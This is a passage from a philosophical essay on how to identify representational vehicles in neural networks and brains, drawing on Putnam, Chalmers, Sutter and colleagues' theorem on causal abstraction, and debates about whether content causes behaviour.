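An experimenter who wants to swap part of a network's state must first decide how to divide that state into parts. The parts might be units, rotated axes or something more contrived. If every division were equally good, a researcher could find almost any vehicle in almost any network, and it would be hard to see how a vehicle found this way could be a definite cause. Philosophers debated an extreme version of this problem long before activation patching existed.

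### A rock that computes

In an appendix to his 1988 book *Representation and Reality*, Hilary Putnam argued that every ordinary physical object implements every *finite-state automaton*, an abstract machine that moves among a fixed set of states according to rules. *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (Chalmers, 1996) explains the argument using a rock between 12:00 and 12:07 and a machine that alternates between states A and B. Outside radiation and gravity keep changing the rock slightly, so it is never in exactly the same total physical state twice. If s₁ stands for the states it passes through in the first minute, s₂ for those in the second, and so on up to s₇, we can define A as "s₁ or s₃ or s₅ or s₇" and B as "s₂ or s₄ or s₆". The rock then goes through the sequence ABABABA, as the machine should, and similar definitions would make it go through any other sequence.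 John Searle likewise claimed that the wall behind him implemented the word processor WordStar.

Chalmers replies that going through the right sequence once is not enough. The rock must go from A to B whenever it is in A, however it got there, and the rules that the machine didn't use on this run must also hold for the rock. Putnam's definitions guarantee neither. If someone had opened a window at 12:03, the rock might have entered a state that belongs to neither list. In *Counterfactuals cannot count*, Bishop (2002) answers with the weaker claim that over a limited time every such object implements the *trace* of an automaton running a program, meaning the states the automaton goes through on one run. Chalmers had already granted something close to this. Whether a trace could be enough for a mind is a separate dispute, but it isn't enough for a vehicle that makes a difference to behaviour,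 because making a difference depends on what would have happened otherwise.

Chalmers himself shows that the reply is weaker than it looks. Suppose the rock contains a clock, which reliably steps through a series of states, and a dial, which stays wherever someone sets it. The rock then has enough reliable transitions to implement every automaton that takes no input. Automata with inputs are harder to find in a rock, but a device with a dial and a complete record of its past inputs implements every automaton that would give the same outputs. For example, suppose one machine outputs 0 whatever number it receives, while another works out whether the number is prime and then outputs 0 either way. If the first machine has a dial and a complete record of its inputs, it implements the second.

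Chalmers blames the use of automata whose states have no parts. He proposes that a computation's states should instead have several components, each in its own physical region, which affect one another as the rules require. The trick with the record then works only if every component keeps a record of all the others. A system with three components would have to triple in size at every step, reaching about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times its original size after 100 steps.

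The requirement of separate regions is much of what rules out the rock, but it is awkward for anyone who thinks that directions are vehicles. In the two-unit network, the sum and the difference of the activities both depend on both units, so they don't have separate regions. Chalmers suspects that his requirement is too strict, because a computer with virtual memory can keep the same item in different places at different times. He leaves open how far anyone could relax it without again counting the rock as implementing the computation.

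### A theorem about neural networks

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved what follows if we relax it completely. They start from causal abstraction, the requirement that interventions on a network and on an algorithm have matching effects, and allow any one-to-one redescription of each layer, however convoluted. They consider only interventions that copy values from runs on other inputs. A network then implements *every* algorithm for its task, provided that five conditions hold:

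1. The possible inputs form a list, even if it is an infinite one, as texts and digital images do.
2. No two inputs produce the same pattern in any layer.
3. In every layer, each possible answer has some pattern that leads to it.
4. The network has enough units, in the right order, to give each of the algorithm's variables its own, with at least one to spare in every layer.
5. The network does the task correctly.

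The second condition makes every layer a record of the input, like the one in Chalmers's example. Sutter and colleagues prove that transformers with random initial weights almost certainly meet this condition if their activations can take any real value.

The two-unit network illustrates how the proof works. A contrived algorithm for recognising vowels first checks whether the sound is the *a* in "cat" and stores the answer as Z. It then fires if Z is "yes" or if the sound is the *o* in "hot". This gives the right output for all three sounds. Under this algorithm, copying Z from a run on "hot" into a run on "cat" should turn the output off, because Z is now "no" and the sound still isn't the *o* in "hot". No rotation of the layer can achieve this, because whichever direction we copy, the activities still sum to at least 1.3 and the output keeps firing.

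An unrestricted redescription avoids this problem. We can label the pattern for "cat" (1, 1), the pattern for "hot" (2, 2) and the pattern for the consonant (3, 3), and define Z as "yes" when the first number is 1. Copying only the first number from one sound to another produces a mixed pair, such as (2, 1), which none of the sounds has. We can therefore assign each mixed pair to a hidden pattern that gives the answer we need.

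| Sound | First label copied from | Labels | Algorithm's answer | Hidden pattern we choose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "cat" | "hot" | (2, 1) | off | (0.1, 0.3) |
| "cat" | consonant | (3, 1) | off | (0.3, 0.1) |
| "hot" | "cat" | (1, 2) | fires | (1.0, 0.4) |
| "hot" | consonant | (3, 2) | fires | (0.4, 1.0) |
| consonant | "cat" | (1, 3) | fires | (0.8, 0.7) |
| consonant | "hot" | (2, 3) | off | (0.2, 0.3) |

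Every swap now has the effect the silly algorithm requires. The general proof extends this to infinite lists of inputs, which is possible because a layer of real-valued units always has unused patterns left. The proof doesn't strictly apply to a chip, which stores activities with limited precision, but a layer of 4,096 sixteen-bit numbers has 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ possible patterns, which is enough for any inputs anyone will try.

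Sutter and colleagues then trained flexible mappings on the equality task to see how much of this happens in practice. With rotations, the algorithm that computes the two matching relations fitted the third layer much worse than the first. With flexible mappings it fitted every layer almost perfectly, so the apparent location of the relations depended on the mapping. Even a network with random weights scored over 80 per cent. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* describes suitable mappings as strikingly difficult to find in these experiments, but that was true mainly of the algorithm that stores the first object's identity, whose score stayed near 50 per cent.

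The results for language models were more extreme. Given "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", a model should continue with "Juana". The algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records the order of the names. Sutter and colleagues fitted it to models from the Pythia family and reached 100 per cent accuracy on swaps in models with random weights. The largest model they tested, with 410 million weights, began to learn the task only after about 3,000 training steps, but the most flexible mapping gave nearly perfect scores from the start of training. A random network doesn't meet the fifth condition, so the theorem doesn't predict this result. The right names must have come largely from the mapping, which Sutter and colleagues had trained to produce them.

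### Restricting the mapping

The obvious remedy is to allow only linear mappings, such as rotations. This excludes the labels in the table, and it has a justification, since the next layer begins by taking weighted sums. But it also rules out some vehicles that seem real, such as those in the recurrent networks that store each position in a sequence at a different order of magnitude. And if a method can find only directions, its results are poor evidence that vehicles are directions. Sutter and colleagues found that scores for linear mappings tracked the language model's progress during training more closely than scores for flexible ones. This inclines them towards the linear view, though they say they can't turn the intuition into a formal argument. Linear mappings also sometimes scored higher than the model's accuracy on the task, so even they may supply part of the answer.

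Chalmers doubts that there is an objective line between natural and unnatural states that could settle the matter by excluding Putnam's states and the labels in the table as unnatural. What looks simple depends on what we treat as basic. Someone who started with the labels would find "the first label is 2" simpler than any sum of activities.

Chalmers later suggests, more promisingly, that a genuine implementation should have a *uniform* mechanism behind each of its transitions. In the small network, the output unit applies the same weights and threshold to every pattern, which explains why all the patterns beyond the line make it fire. No mechanism explains why a first label of 2 should silence the output for "cat" but not for "hot", because we arranged each of the six cases separately. Chalmers admits that he can't say exactly what uniformity requires, and in a deep network it is probably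 a matter of degree. It is also a stronger requirement than interventionism imposes. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* points out that a theory of causes based only on manipulation and control can't rule out a contrived mapping, because every intervention has the predicted effect. Anyone who defends regions and directions as difference-makers therefore needs a further reason to prefer them to the labels.

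An independent theory of content might provide one. If we already knew which states of a system were about something, we could ignore mappings that divide the system up differently. Content could also help when the mappings aren't contrived. Shagrir points out that a system can implement several complex automata at once, and asks whether any theory of implementation avoids this. A simple device shows how this can happen. It has two inputs and one output, each of which can be at a low, middle or high voltage. The output is high if both inputs are high, low if both are low, and otherwise in the middle. If we count only high voltages as 1, the output is 1 only when both inputs are 1, so the device computes "and". If we count middle voltages as 1 too, it computes "or". Both groupings are simple and hold for every possible input, so neither simplicity nor fit with the device's behaviour settles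 whether a middle voltage carries a 0 or a 1.

We could say that which grouping counts depends on what the device is for, or on what its output controls. But a realist wanted to identify vehicles without first deciding what they are about, and would have to give that up, at least in part. This answer may also be circular. Many theories hold that an inner state gets its content from its role in an algorithm, and if so, we can't use the content to decide which algorithm the system implements. The realist might do better to accept both groupings and say that the device has two sets of vehicles. Chalmers thinks it harmless that one system implements several computations, because each description is still objectively true or false of it.

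The remaining proposal is that a mapping should also work for inputs not used to construct it. Our scheme has no labels for a whispered vowel with the pattern (0.6, 0.5), so it gives no prediction, whereas the rule "fires if the sum is above 1" gives the right answer. Similarly, Sutter and colleagues found that their flexible mappings worked for new sentences about familiar names but failed when the test used names absent from training.

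This is probably the best practical test. But the theorem guarantees that a mapping exists for all the possible inputs, including those with unfamiliar names, even though training on a sample didn't find it. So the test shows which mappings a researcher can learn from limited evidence. To conclude that the others don't pick out vehicles, we also have to assume that the network handles new inputs by the same mechanism as old ones, which is close to Chalmers's demand for uniformity.

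### Implementing without explaining

Geiger, Harding and Icard respond to the theorem differently. They are inclined to accept that a network implements an algorithm whenever any suitable mapping exists, but to deny that every such implementation explains much. If we wanted to understand only one precisely defined behaviour of one system at one moment, they find it hard to imagine what more we could ask of a causal explanation. But we almost never want only that. We usually observe a small sample of what a system does and want to know how it will respond to new cases or change with further training.

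Geiger, Harding and Icard give the example of a child who succeeds at the equality task with a pair of shapes and a pair of faces. If our explanation is that she compares two relations, we should expect her to succeed with arrows pointing up and down as well. If she fails, we should conclude that the inner state we took to represent sameness represents, at best, sameness within some narrower range. They think such predictions succeed when the algorithm's vehicles are "native to how the system works". They expect the right restrictions on mappings to differ between brains and artificial networks, and between tasks.

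This seems right about explanation, but it leaves a realist about vehicles with a choice. If every mapping picks out vehicles, then vehicles are everywhere, and we learn almost nothing from hearing that a network contains one. If only the explanatory mappings do, then being a vehicle depends partly on what we want to explain. The second option is less damaging than it sounds, because whether a mapping predicts new cases correctly doesn't depend on our interests, even though which cases matter does. On this option, the important word is "native", which Geiger, Harding and Icard don't define.

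### Finding the same pattern again in a brain

Researchers can't list every possible mapping for a brain, because they can't record its whole state. Mace argues in *The Vehicle Indeterminacy Problem* that this creates a difficulty for realists even without contrived cases. Scientists usually take something to be real when they can detect it repeatedly, with different tools and in different circumstances, because it is then unlikely to be an artefact of one method. A realist about vehicles should therefore be able to find the same pattern of neural activity again, in the same animal on another day or in a different animal. But two patterns are the same only in some respect, and it is often unclear which respect matters.

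One technique makes recently active neurons glow green, so that researchers can see the group involved in a particular memory in one mouse. A group in a second mouse might be similar in where its neurons lie, how they connect to one another or which areas they send signals to. Requiring an exact match would be too strict, since connections vary between brains and change within one brain from moment to moment. Researchers therefore have to decide how close a match is close enough. They face the same decision with single neurons, whether the vehicle is a spike, a sequence of spikes or a firing rate.

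Mace considers whether a realist could avoid the problem by manipulating the pattern and observing its effects. Such an experiment is good evidence that something in the brain has the power to produce those effects. But switching on a group of neurons simultaneously changes where activity occurs, when it occurs and how the neurons affect their neighbours, so the experiment doesn't show which of these has that power.

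Neuroscientists make patterns comparable by *coarse-graining*, or discarding detail. They smooth sequences of spikes and average over electrodes and animals. Readers do something similar when they treat "cat" and "CAT" as the same word. Shea sets requirements for sorting a network's states into types. Mace extends them to patterns in brains and agrees that types which meet them can be useful. But coarse-graining may group together patterns that the brain treats differently, or discard the detail that carries the content. Mace concludes that coarse-graining justifies what neuroscientists do but doesn't justify realism about vehicles.

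The argument is about evidence and does not show that there is no fact to discover. Geneticists tracked genes through their effects for decades before anyone knew what genes were made of. But the argument does challenge anyone who cites the success of neuroscience as a reason to believe in vehicles, because that success may depend on patterns that the researchers partly made.

### Separate contents without separate parts

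In *Contents, Vehicles, and Complex Data Analysis in Neuroscience*, Burnston argues that realists have caused some of their own trouble by wrongly assuming that each content in a process has its own part of the brain, and that these parts act on one another in the order of the steps in an algorithm.

His main example is an experiment that Valerio Mante and colleagues published in 2013. Monkeys watched a field of coloured dots, some of which drifted together to the left or right. A cue told the monkey whether to respond to the direction of motion or to the more common colour, and it answered by looking left or right. Most of the neurons that the researchers recorded in the prefrontal cortex responded to a mixture of motion, colour, cue and choice, and there was no separate group of cells for motion. But the researchers could find a direction for each of the four in the state space of the whole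 population. Motion and colour both changed the state of the population, but only the one that the cue had made relevant consistently moved it along the direction for choice.

Shea describes this system as having one vehicle for the cue and a two-dimensional vehicle for motion and colour. Burnston argues that it could equally be described as having three vehicles, or one vehicle with three dimensions, and that nothing in the data favours any of these descriptions. He also argues that there are no separate stages in time, because every state of the population has a position along all four directions. This second argument is weaker, because the population's state starts near the middle of the choice direction and moves outwards as the monkey decides. Shea could say that the choice isn't represented until the state has moved some way.

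Some neurons seem to represent the value of the option that a monkey chooses. One popular model treats this as a late stage, computed from the values of all the options, but two studies give some reason to doubt that model. In 2015 Laurence Hunt and colleagues found that the correlation with chosen value disappeared once they accounted for how quickly activity rose across the population. Activity rose faster when more was at stake, so the chosen-value signal may be a by-product of that rise. In 2016 Erin Rich and Joni Wallis found that while a monkey chose between two pictures, its neurons switched back and forth between patterns associated with each picture's value. They switched more often when the values were close, and the monkey then took longer to decide. This looks more like one population alternating between the options than like one stage passing a result to the next.

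Burnston still thinks vehicles are real. On his view, a system has distinct vehicles for several contents if variation in each has a distinct effect on how the system's state changes, and if those effects lead it to do its task. The vehicles can use exactly the same neurons, as directions do in an artificial network. This realism is weaker than Shea's, but it still makes the vehicles physical, because the arrangement of the neurons determines how the state changes.

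It is less certain whether that is enough to make them causes. Mante and colleagues found the four directions by analysing recordings from the monkeys' neurons, and did not test them by shifting the neurons' activity along those directions. They did intervene on a recurrent network they had trained to do the same task. When motion was relevant, a brief pulse of motion shifted the network's state towards a choice, while the effect of a brief pulse of colour faded. That is good causal evidence about the model, and it suggests how the monkey's brain might work. The directions in the brain also came from a simplified description of the data that kept 12 of many more dimensions, so Mace could reasonably ask whether the brain keeps the same 12.

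### When researchers can measure everything

Researchers can use artificial networks to find out how much of Mace's problem is due to poor access. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* opens by imagining neuroscientists who could record and alter any activity in a brain as precisely as they liked, and notes that people who study artificial networks often already have this kind of access. They can run the same input twice and get the same pattern, barring small rounding differences. They can also change one property of a layer while holding another fixed, so they needn't guess which of several properties a crude intervention affected.

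They still have to decide when two different patterns count as the same vehicle. In the small network, though, the weights determine more of the answer than one might expect from Mace's argument. The output unit that adds the activities responds alike to "cat" and "hot" but differently to the consonant, while the unit that subtracts them responds alike to "cat" and the consonant but differently to "hot". Whether the layer has returned to the same state therefore depends on which later unit we are asking about. For any given unit, the answer depends on its weights and threshold, not on how a researcher smoothed the data.

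This works neatly because both units either fire or don't. A language model, however, outputs a probability for every possible next token, and almost any change in an earlier layer alters those probabilities a little. If two states had to have exactly the same effects to count as the same vehicle, hardly any vehicle would occur twice. Researchers therefore have to choose how large a difference to ignore.

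Suppose the small network's output has a strength of 1/(1 + e^(−20(s − 1))), where s is the sum of the activities, so that it rises steeply but smoothly around a sum of 1. Both vowels then give an output of almost exactly 1, the consonant gives almost 0, and the whispered vowel, with a sum of 1.1, gives about 0.88. If we ignore differences smaller than 0.1, the whispered vowel counts as a different state from the other two vowels, but if we ignore differences smaller than 0.2, it counts as the same one. The consonant counts as a different state from all three vowels for any limit up to 0.88.

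A realist can use this, because a grouping that survives a wide range of choices depends little on any one of them, just as an object that many instruments detect depends little on any one instrument. But a network need not have such groupings. If its patterns gave every output strength from 0 to 1, the researcher would have to choose where to draw the boundary between "vowel" and "not vowel". The direction (1, 1) would still determine the output, so there could be a fact about which direction mattered even if there were none about which region did.

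The harder problem returns when we compare two networks. Their units don't correspond, so we need a mapping between their states before we can say that the same vehicle occurs in both. That mapping is the standard of similarity that Mace asks for. If we match the networks unit by unit, they will probably share almost nothing. But if we allow any mapping, then by Sutter and colleagues' theorem, two networks that meet its conditions for the same task implement all the same algorithms, and so share every vehicle those algorithms could require.

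## Whether content adds anything to what its vehicle causes

Even if researchers identified which state of a network is the vehicle and showed that it causes the network's behaviour, the fact that the state is about something might make no difference to that behaviour.

Suppose two engineers each train a copy of the small network, one to recognise vowels and the other to pick out ripe tomatoes from measurements of colour and softness. By an unlikely coincidence, the two networks end up with identical weights. Both hidden layers now have the pattern (0.9, 0.8), and both outputs fire. On many theories of content, the pattern represents a vowel in one network and a ripe tomato in the other. But each output unit just adds 0.9 and 0.8, and if someone swapped the chips, both machines would work exactly as before.

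### Three claims that clash

O’Brien, in *How Does Mind Matter?*, calls this the *content causation problem*. He states it for brains, as a conflict between three widely accepted claims:

1. Mental states cause behaviour because of what they represent.
2. What they represent depends partly on things outside the brain, such as its history and surroundings.
3. The brain causes behaviour because of its intrinsic properties, which don't depend on anything outside it.

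Koch points out in *Does Resemblance Really Matter?* that these claims don't strictly contradict each other, because they might describe the same behaviour at two levels. They conflict only if behaviour with a sufficient physical cause has no other cause, a premise of the exclusion argument. But content is harder to defend as a cause than a region of state space is. The exact pattern guarantees that the layer is in the region, so the two need not compete as causes, but not that the layer represents a vowel, since the tomato network has the same pattern. As O'Brien (2015) says in *Rehabilitating Resemblance Redux*, content doesn't supervene on what is in our heads. The pattern also screens off the content in Yablo's sense, because the output would still have fired if the pattern had meant something else.

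Some philosophers reject the third claim by describing behaviour more broadly, so that the two networks behave differently because one detects vowels and the other detects tomatoes. This makes content relevant, but mainly by including the networks' surroundings in the behaviour to be explained. Others reject the second claim and look for a *narrow content* that identical systems must share. Jerry Fodor suggested that narrow content is a function from contexts to truth conditions. For the two networks, it would be something like "a vowel if connected to a microphone in a speech machine, a ripe tomato if connected to sensors in a packing plant". The usual objection is that this isn't what anyone means by content, since someone who thinks about an apple is thinking about a fruit, not a function.

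### Content as a gloss

Egan gives up the first claim. She holds that vehicles are real causes but that content "doesn't causally explain anything". Her two mappings for an adding circuit show where she thinks causation stops:

| Level | Input | Output | What relates them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers (contents) | 2 and 3 | 5 | Addition |
| Numerals (vehicles) | "2" and "3" | "5" | Causation |
| Physical states | Two voltages | A third voltage | Causation |

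The realisation function links the bottom two rows, which describe the same causal process, one more abstractly than the other. The interpretation function links the top two. The number 2, in the top row, doesn't cause anything. Defenders of content usually want a state's content only to explain why the state plays the causal role it does. Egan thinks this reverses the order of explanation, because we choose the content to highlight part of a causal role that the state already has.

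Egan's example is a state in a frog's brain that makes its tongue shoot out at passing insects. Philosophers disagree about whether the state represents a fly, frog food or a small dark moving thing. She thinks the answer depends on what a researcher wants to explain. "Fly" is useful for describing the frog's place in its environment, and "small dark moving thing" for describing how its eyes work. Such contents belong to a *gloss* on the theory. They connect the computation with the ability that researchers set out to explain, help people keep track of what is happening inside the system, and stand in for mechanisms not yet discovered.

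Her "theory proper" describes the mathematical function that the system computes and the structures and steps it uses to do so. This description would be the same for the vowel and tomato networks, since each adds two numbers and compares the sum with 1. But the theory proper also includes an "ecological component", which covers facts about how internal states normally vary with things outside the system. So a complete theory of the vowel network would include the fact that vowels usually produce sums above 1. However, she denies that any natural relation singles out vowels as *the* content, because high sums also go with certain sound waves and certain positions of the speaker's mouth.

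William Bechtel objects that finding out what brain cells represent is often the whole aim of the research. In the 1970s, neuroscientists discovered cells in the rat hippocampus that fire when the animal is in a particular place, which led to a search for other cells involved in navigation. Egan replies that the real achievement was discovering which conditions make each cell fire and how its firing affects later behaviour. Once researchers know that, she argues, saying the cell represents a place adds nothing of theoretical importance.

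Mace and Roskies think this reply underestimates how much the search for vehicles depends on content. Researchers look for neural signals that correlate with something in the experiment, such as the onset of a cue, and provisionally treat those signals as representing it. They then revise the vehicle, its content and its supposed function together. They may first take the vehicle to be one cell's firing rate and later decide it is the timing of that cell's spikes or the activity of a whole population. If researchers need content to decide which structures to believe in, it seems odd to call the structures real and the content a mere gloss. Mace and Roskies suspect the position will collapse into either pragmatism or realism about both vehicles and content.

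Egan can reply that we may need content to find a vehicle but not to say what the vehicle is. Geiger and colleagues used a hypothesis about matching pairs to find the rotated axes in their equality network, but we can now describe those axes as lists of weights. Mace and Roskies allow that a finished theory might be purely causal, though they think it would misrepresent how the science works. I find Egan's reply convincing when the network's weights favour one set of vehicles over the others. It is weaker when several groupings fit equally well and researchers use content to choose between them. Content then helps determine what counts as the vehicle, and a finished theory that left it out would not explain the choice.

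### Content and the wiring

Fred Dretske tried to keep content as a cause by changing what it is supposed to explain. In *Psychological vs. biological explanations of behavior*, he uses a computer mouse to illustrate two kinds of cause. Moving the mouse is the *triggering cause* of the cursor's movement. The hardware and programming are *structuring causes*, because they are the reason moving the mouse moves the cursor. Dretske thinks biological events trigger behaviour, while facts about representation can be among its structuring causes.

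On Dretske's account, as Ludwig (1993) describes it in *Dretske on Explaining Behavior*, an internal state *indicates* a condition if, given the background circumstances, the state occurs only when the condition holds. If learning connects the state to some movement because of what the state indicates, the state acquires the function of indicating that condition. Dretske says that the state then represents the condition. It can also misrepresent the condition, by occurring when the condition doesn't hold.

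Trained networks fit this account fairly well, if we allow that indicators sometimes fail. Training gave the vowel network its output weights because high sums correlated with vowels, and gave the tomato network the same weights because high sums correlated with ripe tomatoes. The output now fires for the same reason in both networks, but they acquired their weights for different reasons.

Ludwig objects that people who ask why someone acted are rarely asking about that person's history of learning. If we became convinced that someone had existed for only five minutes, we would still explain their actions by their beliefs. He also points out that one belief can lead to many kinds of behaviour: someone who believes you have insulted them might hit you, plot against you or do nothing, depending on what else they believe and want. An account of how learning linked the belief to one movement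 can't explain the others. This problem may be less serious for artificial networks than for the simple reinforcement Dretske had in mind, because backpropagation adjusts many connections together and can fit one state to many uses.

Ludwig's most damaging objection is that, on Dretske's account, content comes too late to explain the connection between a state and a movement. A state has content only once learning has already made that connection, and the fact that the state indicated something during learning explains it. Dretske replied that content is still relevant because it points to that earlier fact, but Ludwig asks why we shouldn't just cite the earlier fact. We can't solve the problem by saying that past indication *is* content, because almost anything that has lasted for a while has indicated something.

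This seems right, but citing the content still teaches us something. If someone tells us that a red patch of skin is sunburn, we learn what caused it, even though being sunburn didn't cause the patch. Learning that a state represents vowels may similarly tell us why training gave the state its effects. But Ludwig also notes that there are physical structuring causes as well as physical triggering ones. Every adjustment to the vowel network's weights depended only on the numbers in the machine at the time. Moving the explanation back to training therefore doesn't avoid the exclusion argument.

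### Whether resemblance can do better

O’Brien argues that Dretske's favourite example supports a different theory. A thermostat contains a strip made of two metals, which bends as the room cools and eventually closes a switch that turns on the furnace. Dretske thought that manufacturers use the strip because its state indicates the temperature. But a piece of metal that cooled with the room and kept its shape would also have a state that depended on the room's temperature, and it would never close the switch. If the strip's curvature matched the temperature for some other reason, with no causal link between them, the thermostat would still work. O’Brien concludes that what matters is the match between curvatures and temperatures, and not the causal relation that normally produces it. (Dretske allowed that indication need not be causal, but O’Brien thinks this makes his view close to a theory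 of resemblance.)

The relations among the strip's curvatures mirror the relations among air temperatures, although the strip isn't like the air in any ordinary way. For example, 18 degrees is between 16 and 20, and the strip's curvature at 18 degrees is between its curvatures at 16 and 20. O'Brien calls this *second-order resemblance*. Content could matter this way through intrinsic structure, because the curvatures and their order belong to the strip, and the thermostat's other parts can respond to them.

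Many other things have the same order, such as a list of rising house prices. To explain why the thermostat's strip represents temperature and not prices, O'Brien adds that a vehicle represents something only if it changes how the system is disposed to behave towards that thing. The thermostat's behaviour restricts the possible contents to air temperatures, and resemblance then determines which temperature each curvature represents. Koch asks whether resemblance is still needed. If the system's dispositions are intrinsic properties that cause its behaviour and also connect it to the right things, they may be enough to solve the problem.

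It is also questionable how much of this is intrinsic. The disposition to close a switch at a certain curvature belongs to the thermostat, but the thermostat affects the air temperature only because someone has connected it to a furnace in the same room. Whether it is about *this air* still seems to depend on its surroundings. So I think resemblance explains how the structure of a set of vehicles can be useful, but not how their complete content could be a cause. O'Brien himself says it is unclear whether his solution extends from thermostats to minds.

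The networks that Laakso and Cottrell trained on colours would be a better test than the small network, because the arrangement of their hidden patterns might partly mirror the similarities among the colours. But as with the distances that Mallory discusses, this would help only if later parts of the network used the relations among those patterns.

### Explaining success across different inputs

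When Shea first argued for clusters, he wanted content to explain how a network gets new inputs right. The vehicle alone can explain why the vowel network fires for both a whispered vowel and a cough, since both produce sums above 1. But to explain why firing is a success for the vowel and a mistake for the cough, we have to mention that the network's task is to detect vowels.

In *Representation in Cognitive Science*, Shea (2018) asks what explaining behaviour by content adds if we can already follow every internal step from input to output. Sometimes it adds nothing. When someone fires a rifle, a finger moves the trigger, the trigger releases the firing pin, the charge ignites and the bullet flies out. Saying that the pin's movement represents the finger's movement would just relabel one step in the chain.

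A monkey can learn to choose the larger of two collections of objects. The objects may look or sound different from one trial to the next, and the monkey may reach for them with different movements. An explanation that traces each trial from the sense organs to the muscles treats these as separate cases. But in all of them, the same kind of neural activity can correspond to the number of objects, and the same kind of outcome follows. Shea calls this *bridging*. He compares it to watching a teenager's thumbs on a phone, where the movements look random until we see the game on the screen.

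Shea thinks that content arises when a system reliably produces an outcome because evolution, learning or design has favoured that outcome, and does so by using internal states that correlate with or resemble things in the world. On this view, the vowel and tomato networks differ in content because training shaped them for different tasks. Unlike Egan, Shea holds that this difference is real whether or not anyone finds it useful, because a system's context is as much a fact about it as its internal properties are.

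Shea argues that if we cited the correlations and the history of training without mentioning content, we would miss how often these features occur together and how much else we can predict when they do. If a critic accepts all of this and objects only to calling it "representation", Shea thinks the disagreement is just about a word. Much of his dispute with Egan may also be about the word, since she too puts correlations with the world in the theory proper. They still disagree about whether the system's history helps determine which correlation counts.

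Shea argues that content is at least relevant in the way that properties in Jackson and Pettit's program explanations are, and leaves open whether it is also causally efficacious. This answer is more modest than Dretske's but easier to defend. It also allows the importance of content to vary. Shea describes a thermostat with two sensors, one for sunlight and one for heat, which would have content on his account even though mentioning that content would explain very little. The same is probably true of a network with two hidden units.

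### Face cells and Egan's two demands

In *Decoding Cognitive Neuroscience*, published in *Philosophy of Science*, Heemskerk (2025) tries to defend content on Egan's own terms, accepting that it belongs in the theory proper only if it is both essential and naturalistic. Content is *essential* if scientists classify internal states partly by their content, and if changing the content would make a difference to the system itself. It is *naturalistic* if something other than researchers' convenience determines it.

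The case study is an experiment on macaques, published by Le Chang and Doris Tsao in 2017. They marked points such as the hairline and the edges of the eyes on 200 photographs of faces, and used the points to find the 25 measures of shape that best captured how the faces differed. They found 25 more measures for appearance, which includes skin texture and colour, so 50 numbers described each face. They then recorded from cells in two areas of the macaques' brains. Most cells in one area responded mainly to shape, and most in the other mainly to appearance.

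Each cell seemed to multiply the numbers describing the face by its own weights and add the results. With one number for shape and one for appearance, a face might be described as (3, 1). A shape cell with weights (1, 0) would respond with 3, and an appearance cell with weights (0, 1) would respond with 1. Heemskerk argues that both kinds of cell compute the same mathematical function, a weighted sum, so Chang and Tsao must be distinguishing them by what they represent.

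This is the least convincing step. A unit that adds two activities and a unit that subtracts one from the other both compute weighted sums, but nobody would say they compute the same function. Heemskerk anticipates this objection and replies that the weights would look arbitrary, and would not explain how the monkey recognises faces, unless we knew which features of a face they applied to. That is true, but Egan could put the relation between cells and facial features in the ecological component of her theory.

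Heemskerk therefore needs to show that content is narrower than everything a cell's activity correlates with, and the paper is stronger on this point. A system can represent only what its sensors can distinguish and its later parts can read. Suppose a neuron fires 50 times a second for green and 100 times for blue, but the neurons it feeds respond to any rate above 50 as they do to 50. A researcher could use the neuron to tell the colours apart, but the animal could not. These limits come from the system, not from anyone's explanatory interests. They also rule out some familiar descriptions. In this experiment "shape" has a precise technical meaning but "face" does not, so Heemskerk agrees with Egan that calling these cells representations of faces is only a gloss.

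Chang and Tsao showed that researchers could reconstruct a face from the activity of about 200 cells. They proposed that the brain reads this activity in a similar way. Heemskerk accepts that their proposal needs further testing, as a similar proposal about an artificial network would after a successful probe.

To show that a change of content would make a difference to the system, Heemskerk imagines that every face becomes as flat as a mannequin's but gives off its own sound, and that the cells come to represent sounds instead of shapes. The monkey would either stop recognising faces or recognise them in a new way, and scientists would need a different theory. But the vowel and tomato networks also need different theories, at least of their tasks, although they are the same inside. We could tell them apart by their sensors, but those are outside the two chips. If Egan requires only a difference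 in our theory, content easily meets the demand. If Egan requires a difference in what happens inside the system, these networks seem to show that content can change without one.

### What each answer requires of the vehicle

All these answers require vehicles that affect behaviour, but they differ in what else they require. In the vowel network, having a sum above 1 meets some of these further requirements better than others.

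| Answer | What the vehicle needs | Does a sum above 1 qualify? |
|---|---|---|
| Egan | A causal role in the task, and a content that researchers assign to it | Yes |
| Dretske | A link to the output that learning created because of what the state indicated | Yes, with a looser notion of indication, but not in a copy made by accident |
| O’Brien | A place in a set of states whose relations mirror those among the things represented and affect behaviour | Barely, because the output responds only to whether the sum is above 1 |
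| Shea | An internal property that occurs across varied inputs and helps the system achieve an outcome that training has favoured | Yes, if the network copes with varied voices |
| Heemskerk | Information that the sensors can supply and later parts can read | Yes |

Dretske's requirement is harder to meet in deep networks. Training changes earlier and later layers together, so a direction that carries a content at the end of training may have carried a different content, or no clear one, when later layers began to respond to it. To show that later layers came to respond to the direction because of what it indicated, researchers would have to track it through training as well as test it in the finished network.

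## Views on which content needs no causing vehicle

Some philosophers think that content doesn't need an inner state that affects behaviour. They think we can correctly say that a system believes something, or usefully say that it represents something, even if no state inside it carries that content.

### The chess program that wanted its queen out

Daniel Dennett describes a chess programmer who said of a rival's program, "It thinks it should get its queen out early." The remark helped opponents predict how the program would play, but nothing in the program, at any level, amounted to a goal or belief about moving the queen early.

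Dennett is an *interpretationist*: he holds that a system has whatever beliefs and desires best make sense of its behaviour, assuming that it is fairly rational. If attributing them predicts its behaviour well enough, nothing further is needed for the system to have them. The view developed alongside a 1970s project called radical interpretation, which Chalmers (2025) applies to machines in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*. David Lewis imagined working out what a man called Karl believes from all the physical facts about him. Donald Davidson's interpreter could use only Karl's behaviour, and so couldn't use facts about the inside of Karl's head to reject an attribution.

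If a chess program stores no belief about the queen, something else must cause it to move the queen early. Cummins (1986), in *Inexplicit Information*, describes several programs that would do this without such a belief. One considers its least valuable pieces first and turns to the queen only when it finds no other acceptable move. It also scores aggressive moves highly, and these are rare early in the game, so it turns to the queen too soon. Another uses poor tactics to control the centre, and good opponents exploit them until only the queen can protect its knights, so the cause is partly in the opponents' play. A further program simply executes an instruction to move the queen early.

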